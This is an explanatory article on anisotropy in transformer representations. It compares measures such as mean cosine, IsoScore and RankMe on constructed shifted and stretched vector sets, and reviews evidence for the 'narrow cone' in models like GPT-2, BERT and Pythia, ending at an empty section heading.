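# Anisotropy of transformer representations: whether the architecture causes it and whether it signals hallucination

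## What does it mean for a transformer's representations to be anisotropic?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, represents text as vectors. Each vector is a list of numbers that defines a direction in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions. The representations are anisotropic when the vectors are spread unevenly over the possible directions, and isotropic when they are spread evenly. In many trained transformers, the vectors for unrelated words point in much the same direction, as if they all lay inside a narrow cone with its tip at the origin.

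Researchers disagree about whether the cone comes from the architecture, the training objective or the training procedure. A separate line of work uses the geometry of the vectors to guess whether a model's answer is false.

### From text to vectors and back

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has an index that identifies its row in the input embedding table, a matrix with d learned values per row. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the phrase "thanks for all the" becomes the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model fetches those four rows. The width d was 512 in the original 2017 transformer, and some later models use 8,192. Because word order matters, the simplest designs add a second learned vector that represents the token's position.

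From this point on, each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of blocks: 12 in small models, 96 or more in large ones. A block has two working parts, a self-attention layer and a feedforward layer. Each part reads the running vector, computes an update from it and adds the update back. After L blocks the vector is therefore a plain sum,

h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_L,

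where h_0 is the input embedding and each u is what one block added. The value of the sum at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. The additive design matters for anisotropy. If some component adds roughly the same vector to every token's stream, the whole set of hidden states shifts in that direction, and the shift persists until a later component adds something that cancels it.

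Self-attention is the one step that moves information between tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" has to include information from "chicken" and "road". The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then scores every token up to and including the current one by taking the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key, and dividing by the square root of the number of coordinates in the key. A dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The layer adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights and multiplies the sum by one more matrix to get the update.

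Softmax converts gaps between scores into ratios between weights. A gap of 1 gives one token about 2.7 times the weight of another, and a gap of 5 gives it about 148 times. Large scores can therefore produce "sharp" attention, with nearly all the weight on a few tokens. One explanation of the cone starts from this sharp attention. Each transformer layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel; the original transformer had eight per layer. The feedforward layer that follows is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately.

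Most current transformers apply layer normalisation to a token's vector before each of the two parts reads it. This step subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Unlike centring, it does not subtract the mean vector of a whole set of tokens, so a direction that all tokens share can survive it. The learned offset is also identical for every token, so training can use it to push all the normalised vectors in one direction or to cancel an existing push.

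After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and takes its dot product with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a softmax turns them into a probability for every possible next token.

### Three sets of vectors

"The embeddings of a transformer" can refer to its input embeddings, its output embeddings or its hidden states. The input embeddings are the rows of the table at the bottom of the model, one for each vocabulary item and the same in every sentence. The output embeddings, also one per vocabulary item, are the vectors at the top that the model compares with its last hidden state to score candidates for the next token. The hidden states lie in between and depend on context, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about a river and another in a sentence about a loan, and a new one at every layer. *A Primer on the Inner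 Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses one matrix for the input embeddings, another for the output embeddings, and a separate symbol for the hidden state at each position and layer.

Many models use the same table for input and output embeddings, a practice known as weight tying, so any change that training makes to the output embeddings also changes the input embeddings. The hidden states are still a different population. An average over the table counts each vocabulary item once, however rare, whereas an average over the hidden states of ordinary text counts "the" thousands of times and leaves out many items.

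Papers nevertheless apply claims about one set of vectors to another. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes token or sentence embeddings that concentrate in a narrow cone, and supports this with a single list of references that mixes work on static word vectors, output embeddings and contextual hidden states. Applying a claim about one of these to another requires an argument. For example, a well-known theory holds that training pushes the embeddings of rare tokens in a common direction. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) remarks that even where this happens, it is unclear why it should make the hidden states drift at deeper layers.

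### Cosine similarity, and why a high average is surprising

The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. For example, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) have a dot product of 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, so their cosine is 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4). These each have length 5 and their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Adding the same vector to both reduces the angle between them from 90 degrees to about 16, even though the difference between them stays the same.

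Two random directions in high-dimensional space are usually close to orthogonal. In d dimensions their cosine averages 0 and has a variance of 1/d, which *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) puts at about 0.0013 for 768 dimensions, giving a standard deviation of 0.036. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) notes that more than 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero, so at 768 dimensions nearly all cosines lie between −0.11 and 0.11. In three dimensions, by contrast, every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so a high value between two random vectors would be unremarkable.

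The dot product of two random vectors is a sum of d terms, each as likely to be negative as positive. The terms mostly cancel, so the typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of d. The product of the two lengths grows with d itself, so the cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by that product, is typically on the order of 1/√d.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, reach the same conclusion by picturing the vectors on a sphere, with the first at the north pole. If the second vector has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The coordinate along the polar axis is the cosine between the two vectors, so when d is large, almost every random vector lies close to the equator. They also show that, for large d and any positive number ρ, the chance that the cosine's absolute value exceeds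 √(ρ/d) is at most e^(−ρ/3). At 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to a ρ of about 31, which gives a bound of roughly 4 in 100,000.

Those odds are for a single pair, but the standard statistic in this field, the mean cosine, averages over many randomly chosen pairs. For random directions, that average should be much closer to zero than a single cosine is. Godey and colleagues checked the baseline by drawing pairs from an isotropic normal distribution at increasing widths. With 16 dimensions, the cosines still varied widely. At the widths of real models, they shrank towards zero, and the average cosines of typical transformers were well outside the range that isotropic samples would produce. A cosine of 0.2 for a random pair is therefore unremarkable in 16 dimensions but extremely rare in 768.

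Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal only if their mean is zero, a condition that *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) states explicitly. A shared offset violates this condition. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a common part of length m and an individual, random part of length s. In high dimensions, the individual parts are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the common part, so the mean cosine is about m²/(m² + s²). This is 0.5 if the two parts are equally long and 0.9 if the common part is three times as long. The offset, or drift, therefore does not have to be very large to produce a pronounced cone.

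A set of vectors can also be anisotropic without any drift. If the set is centred on the origin but stretched along one line, pairs of vectors point the same way about as often as they point opposite ways, so the mean cosine stays near 0. Researchers therefore also measure how variance is divided among directions. A trained model's vectors are not random draws, and some common structure is to be expected because words share grammar and differ hugely in frequency. A mean cosine well above the random baseline needs an explanation, but it does not show that anything has gone wrong.

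### What "inherent to the architecture" could mean

Two papers published in 2024 have titles that contradict each other. Godey and colleagues called anisotropy inherent to self-attention. Machina and Mercer, in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, reported that the large models of the Pythia family, a series of openly released language models, have isotropic embedding spaces. How far the findings conflict depends on what "inherent" means, and it has at least three possible meanings here.

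*Present before training.* On this reading, the architecture tilts vectors towards a common direction even while its weights are still random. A quick test is to feed varied inputs to untrained blocks and compare the mean cosine similarity between the inputs with that between the outputs. Godey and colleagues ran such a test on a block with the starting weights of BERT, an early and much-studied transformer, and found that the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs. We can infer little from such a result about the size of the effect in a trained model, because training can amplify or undo a small initial tilt.

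Anisotropy may be *produced by any successful training*, meaning that it can be absent at the start but no transformer can learn its task well without acquiring it. Surveys of models can make this universal claim more plausible, but a single sound counterexample would refute it. The large Pythia models are the obvious candidate, though whether they qualify depends on which vectors count. Machina and Mercer attribute these models' isotropy to the last layer normalisation, which training had tuned for it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, measured the residual stream inside a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and found it far less isotropic than that of Mamba, a state-space model of the same size that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. Proving the claim would require theory, for example a demonstration that attention cannot become sharp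 unless queries and keys drift. Godey and colleagues say that they have no such proof, and that their work correlates factors without establishing causes.

*Common in practice but avoidable.* The weakest reading is that the usual combination of architecture, objective and optimiser tends to produce a cone, and another combination would not. Surveys of existing models can show that the cone is common. To show that it is avoidable, someone has to change one ingredient, hold the others fixed, retrain, and get a model that predicts just as well without the cone. Subtracting the mean vector from a finished model's hidden states doesn't show this, because training still produced the cone.

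Ben-Artzy and Schwartz examined Jamba2, a hybrid model that alternates attention layers with Mamba layers. They found that the share of variance along the leading direction rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed. This is good evidence that attention contributes to anisotropy in this model, but it doesn't show whether attention would do so under every training procedure.

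The second and third readings can't both be true, but the first is compatible with either. An untrained transformer could tend to produce representations that lie in a cone, and a well-chosen training procedure could still remove that tendency. In that case, both 2024 titles would be defensible.

### Hallucination and how to score a detector

A hallucination is model output containing a claim that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should rest on. A claim can be one without the other. A summary may add a true fact that the source document never mentions, or it may faithfully repeat the document's error. A detector's results therefore depend on whether its test data label false claims or unsupported ones.

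Most detectors give each text a number, with higher values for greater suspicion. The standard measure of such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated text above a randomly chosen sound one. For example, two hallucinated answers and three sound ones can be paired in six ways. If the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of those pairs, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, while a value well below 0.5 means that the signal is real but hallucinated texts tend to score lower. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it does not provide a threshold for flagging a text, and where hallucinations are rare, most of the texts that a high-AUROC detector flags can still be sound.

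Hidden states are available while a model generates text, with little extra computation, and they may contain signs of unreliability that don't appear in the finished text. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that hidden states stay inside the cone when a question is familiar and leave it when the question is unfamiliar and the model has to extrapolate.

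## How is anisotropy measured, and why do the measures disagree?

A model's vectors can cluster on one side of the origin, or spread further along some directions than others. Most measures of anisotropy respond to only one of these properties. Two artificial sets of 768-dimensional vectors show which property each measure responds to. Both sets start as random noise, with independent coordinates that have a mean of 0 and a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The *shifted set* is then made by adding 83.14 to the first coordinate of every vector. The *stretched set* is made by adding 83.14 to the first coordinate in a random half of the vectors and subtracting 83.14 from it in the other half.

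### Measures of a shared offset

Mean cosine, the most common measure, is an average over N randomly chosen pairs of vectors (x_i, y_i):

mean cosine = (1/N) Σ cos(x_i, y_i).

In the shifted set, the squared length of the shared offset is m = 83.14², or about 6,912. The noise adds about 768 to each vector's squared length, or 1 per coordinate. The mean cosine is roughly the offset's share of the total squared length, m/(m + 768) = 6,912/7,680 = 0.9.

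In the stretched set, two vectors have a cosine of about 0.9 if their first coordinates have the same sign and about −0.9 if the signs differ. Both cases are equally common, so the mean cosine is about 0, the same as for a perfectly isotropic set, even though almost no pairs of these vectors are close to perpendicular.

A second measure compares the length of the mean vector μ with the average length of the vectors:

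mean-norm ratio = ‖μ‖ / mean of ‖x_i‖.

The ratio is 83.1/87.6, or 0.95, for the shifted set and about 0 for the stretched one. This ratio gives nearly the same information as the mean cosine. If every vector has length 1, the average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of the mean vector, because both are the same double sum of dot products. When lengths vary little, the mean cosine is close to the square of the ratio. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured both in three code language models. The lowest ratios across layers were 0.97, 0.85 and 0.92. Their squares are 0.94, 0.72 and 0.85, close to the lowest mean cosines of 0.94, 0.74 and 0.84.

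Godey and colleagues tested whether the mean cosine rises and falls with the length of the mean vector from layer to layer, as it should if drift explains anisotropy. In several models, including the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base, they found no significant correlation. But they used the raw length ‖μ‖ without dividing it by the typical length of the vectors, which can also change between layers. A high mean cosine always implies that the vectors, once scaled to length 1, share an offset, so the missing correlations are weak evidence for a cone without drift.

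### Measures of uneven variance

The other family of measures starts from the covariance matrix, a d × d table for vectors with d coordinates. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries measure how strongly pairs of coordinates vary together. The matrix is computed from deviations from the mean, so adding the same vector to every vector in the set does not change it. Some rotation of the axes always makes the off-diagonal entries zero. The rotated axes are the principal components, and the variances along them, λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_d, are the eigenvalues of the matrix.

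The simplest summary is the variance share of the first principal component:

first-component share = λ_1 / (λ_1 + … + λ_d).

All 768 eigenvalues of the shifted set are 1, so the share is 1/768, or 0.13%. In the stretched set, the first coordinate has a variance of 6,913 and the other 767 have a variance of 1 each, so the share is 6,913/7,680, or 90%.

Many papers compute such figures from singular values instead. If the N vectors form the rows of a matrix, its singular values σ_k measure how much the matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. For a centred set, σ_k² is N times λ_k. Without centring, σ_k² is N times the k-th eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix, which is the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ, where μ is the mean. The shifted and stretched sets have the same second-moment matrix, with 6,913 in the first diagonal position and 1 in the others, so any measure that depends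 only on uncentred singular values gives both sets the same value.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) defined the share of variance explained by the first component as σ_1²/Σσ_k², without centring the data. Under that formula, both sets score 90%. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) reports the top eigenvalue for its data with and without centring, and notes that the uncentred value depends on both the mean direction and the spread around it.

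Effective rank is a smooth count of the directions in use. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, took the formula from earlier work by Roy and Vetterli and applied it to image models. It turns the singular values into shares that add up to 1 and takes the exponential of their entropy:

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), with p_k = σ_k / Σσ_j.

They also add a tiny constant to each p_k for numerical stability. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is k. The original method does not centre the data, so the shifted and stretched sets both score about 552 out of a possible 768. Centring raises the shifted set's score to 768 but leaves the stretched set's score at about 552.

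Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same training method, because rank is not the only influence on performance. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that larger batches consistently raised effective rank and that lower weight decay, a penalty on large weights, substantially reduced it, but neither change reliably improved performance. A difference in rank between two models may therefore come from their training settings.

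Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a score from 0 to 1 that depends only on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Their procedure first rescales the list of eigenvalues to length √d. It then measures the distance from this list to (1, 1, …, 1), the list that perfectly even variance would give. Dividing by the largest possible distance, √(2(d − √d)), gives the isotropy defect δ, which goes into the final formula:

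IsoScore = ((d − δ²(d − √d))² − d) / (d(d − 1)).

This looks opaque, but it simplifies. Both lists have length √d, so the squared distance between them is 2d minus twice their dot product. That dot product is √d·Σλ_k/√(Σλ_k²), and substituting it into the formula gives

IsoScore = (P − 1)/(d − 1), where P = (Σλ_k)² / Σλ_k².

P is the participation ratio, another smooth count of directions. It equals k when k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none. A line therefore has an IsoScore of 0. A set spread evenly over all dimensions scores 1, and one spread evenly over half the dimensions scores about 0.5 when there are many dimensions. The shifted set has an IsoScore of 1. For the stretched set, P is 7,680²/(6,913² + 767), or about 1.23, and the IsoScore is 0.0003.

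IsoScore and RankMe can give very different results for the same data, even after centring. RankMe counts 552 directions in use in the stretched set, while the participation ratio counts only 1.23. RankMe uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so the dominant direction counts 83 times as much as any other. The participation ratio squares the variances, so the dominant direction outweighs the other 767 combined. A near-zero IsoScore can mean that the vectors lie almost on a line, or that they fill the space well apart from one extreme coordinate.

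The first-component share also limits the IsoScore. If the share is p, then P cannot exceed 1/p², so a 768-dimensional set with a share of one half has an IsoScore of at most 0.004. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz write that IsoScore and first-component share both increase after the attention layers of Jamba2. They interpret the change as a move towards anisotropy, so they probably meant that IsoScore decreases.

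### A measure that mixes both

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied static word vectors, which give each word one vector in every context. They used a function Z that takes a direction c, a vector of length 1, and adds up an exponential over all word vectors v:

Z(c) = Σ exp(c·v), and I = min Z(c) / max Z(c).

The minimum and maximum run over all directions c. If the vectors spread evenly around the origin, Z is about the same in every direction and I is close to 1. In the series expansion of Z, the first term that varies with c depends on the sum of the vectors, and it is zero in every direction only if their mean is zero. The next term depends on the squared singular values, and it is the same in every direction only if they are all equal. A nonzero mean and uneven variance therefore both lower I, which is practically 0 for both the shifted and the stretched set.

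Nobody can check every direction, so Mu and Viswanath tried only the eigenvectors of the uncentred matrix. The score rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for the word2vec vectors after they subtracted the mean and removed the three leading directions, and from 0.065 to 0.6 for the GloVe vectors after they removed two directions. Either property can change the score I, so we can't tell from a low score which one is responsible. The score also depends on scale, since doubling every vector doubles every exponent.

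| Measure | Shifted set | Stretched set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mean-norm ratio | 0.95 | 0 |
| Partition-function score I | about 0 | about 0 |
| First-component share, centred | 0.13% | 90% |
| First-component share, uncentred | 90% | 90% |
| RankMe, uncentred | 552 | 552 |
| RankMe after centring | 768 | 552 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.0003 |

### Drift and uneven variance are separate properties

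Two papers could both measure the shifted set correctly and still disagree. One could report it as highly anisotropic because its mean cosine is 0.9, and the other as perfectly isotropic because its IsoScore is 1. For the stretched set, their conclusions would be reversed. Mean cosine measures drift and IsoScore measures uneven variance, and either can occur without the other, so neither number predicts the other.

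Real vectors often have both a nonzero mean and much of their variation in a few dimensions. In the word vectors that Mu and Viswanath examined, the length of the mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the average vector length. After they subtracted the mean, much of what remained lay in about 8 of 300 dimensions.

In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) separated the two properties in trained transformers. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on a sentiment task with an added penalty on high mean cosine. The penalty pushed the mean of the hidden states towards zero but left the variance almost as uneven as it can be. The models' last layers scored only 0.004, 0.007 and 0.007 on a version of IsoScore adapted to small samples.

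The two properties can also cause different problems. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found mean cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 in the layers where languages shared most structure. One method it tested finds each vector's nearest neighbours by cosine. Centring the vectors first changed its scores by only 0.003 on average over 21 models, so the drift did little harm there. Methods that first keep only the directions with the most variance failed more severely.

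Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 ways of comparing text embeddings on 19 models. When a few directions dominated the variance, comparisons that used the rank order of coordinates beat cosine similarity by around 20% in relative terms. Removing the highest-variance directions nearly eliminated this advantage, but only in models where those directions had dominated. This makes uneven variance a likely cause of cosine's poor results.

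### How the measures did in tests

Rudman and colleagues used six tests on artificial data to compare five measures: IsoScore, mean cosine, the partition-function score, the share of variance in the leading components, and an estimate of intrinsic dimension (the dimension of the surface on which the points appear to lie). Only IsoScore passed all six tests.

One test moved an evenly spread 10-dimensional cloud away from the origin. Mean cosine and the partition-function score changed, although the shape of the cloud did not. A second test kept the cloud centred and raised the variance in one dimension from 1 to 75. The partition-function score fell, as it should, but mean cosine stayed at its isotropic value. In a third test, rotating a two-dimensional cloud made the partition-function score vary between 0.445 and 0.673, because trying only the eigenvectors makes the result depend on the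 choice of axes. A fourth test spread 25-dimensional data evenly over between 1 and 25 dimensions, and only IsoScore rose in proportion to the number of dimensions used.

They also multiplied all the variances by a constant, which should not change the score. Mean cosine failed, but the points in this test had a mean of 3 in every coordinate, so the failure repeats the result of moving the cloud. In the last test, they mixed points from a line with points from a round cloud and checked whether the score followed the proportions. Mean cosine and variance share both failed.

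How serious these failures are depends on how isotropy is defined. Rudman and colleagues define it as a property of the covariance matrix alone, so any measure that responds to the mean fails by definition. Machina and Mercer define it as an even distribution around the origin, which makes drift a form of anisotropy. Under their definition, IsoScore, rather than mean cosine, gives the wrong answer for the shifted set. Mean cosine gives the wrong answer for the stretched set under either definition, which is the more serious objection to using it alone.

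On centred data, the partition-function score is near 1, the value for maximal isotropy, only if the variances are nearly equal or the vectors are short. Rudman and colleagues go too far when they write that centring makes the score indicate maximal isotropy. In their own test on centred data, the score fell as one variance grew.

### Criticism of IsoScore

Rudman and Eickhoff, two of IsoScore's inventors, later showed that it is not differentiable, so a model cannot train on it directly, and that it underestimates isotropy when the sample is small. When they drew samples from a 768-dimensional distribution with a true score of 0.86, the measured score fell far below that unless the sample was much larger than the number of dimensions.

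The error arises because a small sample will, by chance, vary more in some directions than in others. Under random-matrix theory, the expected score for N points from a perfectly even normal distribution in d dimensions is roughly N/(N + d). The score is therefore about 0.5 instead of 1 when there are as many points as dimensions, and only 0.91 with ten times as many points. Rudman and Eickhoff addressed both problems with IsoScore*, which blends the sample's covariance matrix with one from a much larger sample. IsoScore* stayed stable with 700 points in 768 dimensions.

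IsoScore is also a single number for the whole set, and *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) points out that it does not measure isotropy locally. A set of several round clusters arranged along a line could score close to 0, even though the vectors in each cluster spread evenly around its centre.

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, questioned whether a high score is desirable. They argued that a set of vectors cannot be isotropic by IsoScore and also form well-separated clusters, which a linear classifier needs. To test this, they adjusted word and sentence vectors directly to improve performance on four classification tasks. IsoScore fell as the clusters became clearer, with correlations from −0.81 to −0.98.

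The conflict is unavoidable only when there are few categories. If each of K categories collapses to a single point in d-dimensional space, the points span at most K − 1 directions, so the IsoScore is at most (K − 2)/(d − 1), which is 0 for two categories. With more categories than dimensions, tight clusters can be evenly spaced around the origin and score 1. Language models predict one of tens of thousands of tokens and usually have far fewer dimensions, so this argument does not show that their vectors must be anisotropic.

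### Which vectors go into the sample

Even with the same formula, the result depends on which vectors researchers compare. Godey and colleagues drew pairs uniformly from an entire corpus. Tokens from the same text share a topic and a context, so pairs within one text can be more alike even without a cone common to all texts. Ethayarajh separated these two sources of similarity by measuring similarity within sentences and subtracting a baseline from random words in different contexts. By this method, words in the same sentence were more alike than random words in BERT but not in GPT-2.

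The within-sentence measure compares each word's vector with the sentence average, which includes that word, and this raises the score. Among n unrelated, isotropic vectors of equal length, each has a cosine of about 1/√n with their average. A 25-word sentence would therefore score about 0.2 even if its word vectors were unrelated.

Averaging a text's token vectors into one vector has a larger effect. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that, when token vectors are anisotropic, the cosine between two such averages rises with text length, regardless of content. Averaging preserves the offset that all the tokens share but partly cancels the parts specific to each token. If those parts are independent, the squared norm of their average is inversely proportional to the number of tokens. A mean cosine of 0.5 between single tokens then becomes 0.98 between averages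 of 50 tokens, and 0.1 becomes 0.85.

Diera and colleagues measured mean cosines from 0.74 to 0.98 in code models, but they averaged the vectors over whole programs, so these figures are not comparable with those for single tokens. They also found that, in one model, the apparent closeness of programming languages to English correlated with program length, as strongly as 0.96. They therefore centred the vectors and compared only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

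Sample size is a weaker explanation for disagreement about mean cosine. Rudman and colleagues used 250,000 pairs and found transformers much more isotropic by this measure than earlier studies had, some of which used only 1,000 pairs. They suggested sampling noise was the likely reason. But a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 0.032, whatever the number of dimensions. That is too small to turn a value near 0 into one of 0.6. Differences in texts, layers or processing are more plausible explanations. Rudman and colleagues' advice to use far more vectors than dimensions is sound for IsoScore, which depends on the entire covariance matrix.

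Results also vary by layer. In the code model CodeLlama, the mean cosine ranged from 0.74 in one layer to 0.97 in another, so a single figure for a model means little without the layer. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both mean cosine and IsoScore for each layer, so readers can distinguish drift from uneven variance.

Finally, the same layer can give different results before and after layer normalisation. For the shifted set, normalisation would divide each vector by about 3.2 and reduce the shared offset from 83 to about 26. A learned offset of −26 in the first coordinate would then cancel it and bring the mean cosine from 0.9 to nearly 0. The stretched set has no shared offset to cancel, but a small learned gain on the first coordinate could bring its variance in line with the others. Two studies of the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions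 if one measures the residual stream and the other measures the normalised output. This possibility bears on the dispute over Pythia.

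## How widespread is the narrow cone in language models?

Researchers have found a cone in almost every language model whose hidden states they have compared, though the large Pythia models are a disputed exception. The cone's width depends on the layer, the measure and the text. Word vectors that predate transformers show weaker forms of the same geometry.

### From word2vec to GPT-2

In the static English word vectors that Mu and Viswanath examined, the length of the mean vector was 0.25 to 0.54 times the average length of a word vector. This corresponds to mean cosines between word vectors of roughly 0.06 to 0.29, so the vectors did form a cone, though a wide one.

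After centring, a word's position along the two leading directions largely reflected how common the word was. Removing the mean and the leading directions from word2vec and GloVe brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was GloVe on the small RG65 dataset, where the score fell from 77.0 to 74.4. Most of what the vectors shared therefore had little to do with meaning.

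Ethayarajh extended the question to vectors that depend on context, using sentences from a series of text-similarity tasks. In GPT-2, the mean cosine was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. It also tended to rise with depth in BERT and in ELMo, a recurrent network without self-attention, although in BERT it was higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds each vector from a word's spelling regardless of context, was close to isotropic.

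Ethayarajh inferred that anisotropy is inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it. The comparison gives some support for this, but hidden layers differ from input layers in more than their use of context. A model can also develop a cone without self-attention, as ELMo did.

### A few coordinates supply most of the cosine

Any cosine splits exactly into one contribution per coordinate, u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

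*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) averaged each of these terms over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia for four transformers, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the mean cosine. The last column of the table gives the largest contributor's actual share in the layer with the highest mean cosine.

| Model | Input | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Largest single contribution |
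|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 76% |
| BERT | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 88% |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 66% |
| XLNet | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 99.6% |

In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the average over the others was close to 0. Such coordinates are called outlier dimensions. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to the mean cosine similarity in each layer, the mean fell to 0.25 or less in every layer.

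Their conclusion that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates, and not a property of the whole space, goes too far. The angle between two vectors doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so the vectors lie in a cone whether its centre line follows one coordinate or runs diagonally across all 768. Even a mean cosine of 0.25 would be well above the isotropic baseline. Surprisingly, the cones lie close to one, two or three coordinate axes, whereas a randomly chosen direction would have a small component along every coordinate. A good explanation of the cone should therefore include something that treats coordinates individually, as the gains in layer normalisation do.

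The outlier dimensions also determined which pairs of tokens looked similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosine similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. Yet when they set such coordinates to zero inside GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' predictions barely changed, though the effect on BERT was larger. In all four models, the values in these coordinates depended strongly on whether the token was a full stop or came first in the input.

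To keep the outliers from dominating the cosines, the researchers standardised the vectors by subtracting the mean and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gave every coordinate equal weight. They built one vector per word by averaging its hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences, then compared the cosines with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising improved agreement with the human ratings in almost every layer, except for the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which had seemed to lose word meaning, now matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers or better.

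Subtracting the mean without rescaling also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The outlier dimensions in those layers have both a large mean and a large variance, so the layers have the problems of both the shifted and the stretched sets.

Removing five coordinates also changed one of Ethayarajh's results. In the upper layers of GPT-2, two occurrences of the same word had seemed hardly more alike than two random words. Without those outlier coordinates, they were clearly more alike than random words in every layer.

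### Round clusters inside a cone

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, accepted that the vectors as a whole fall within a narrow cone, but argued that isotropy exists inside it. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces among the hidden states of models such as BERT. Later papers call this result local isotropy, meaning that nearby vectors are spread roughly evenly within their neighbourhood.

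A small example shows how both descriptions can be true. Two round clusters of equal size lie in 768 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every coordinate around its centre. One centre is at 60 on the first axis and 30 on the second, and the other is at 60 and −30. Two vectors from the same cluster have a cosine of about 0.85, and two from different clusters about 0.51, so the mean cosine is 0.68. The gap between the clusters puts 54% of the variance on the second axis, which lowers the IsoScore to 0.003. The set is strongly anisotropic by both measures. Subtracting each cluster's centre from its vectors removes the anisotropy, giving a mean cosine of 0 and an IsoScore of 1.

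Mean cosine similarity can't establish local isotropy by itself, because it is near 0 for any centred cluster, even one stretched into a line. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) instead grouped hidden states with k-means clustering, centred each group and applied the partition-function score. BERT and RoBERTa were then almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from isotropic, contrary to what Cai and colleagues had found. The paper suggests that the results may differ because Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity.

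That is plausible, but the partition-function score depends on scale, so GPT-2's extreme coordinates could lower it even within a cluster. Local isotropy is fairly well supported for BERT and RoBERTa but unsettled for GPT-2.

### Which layers are most anisotropic?

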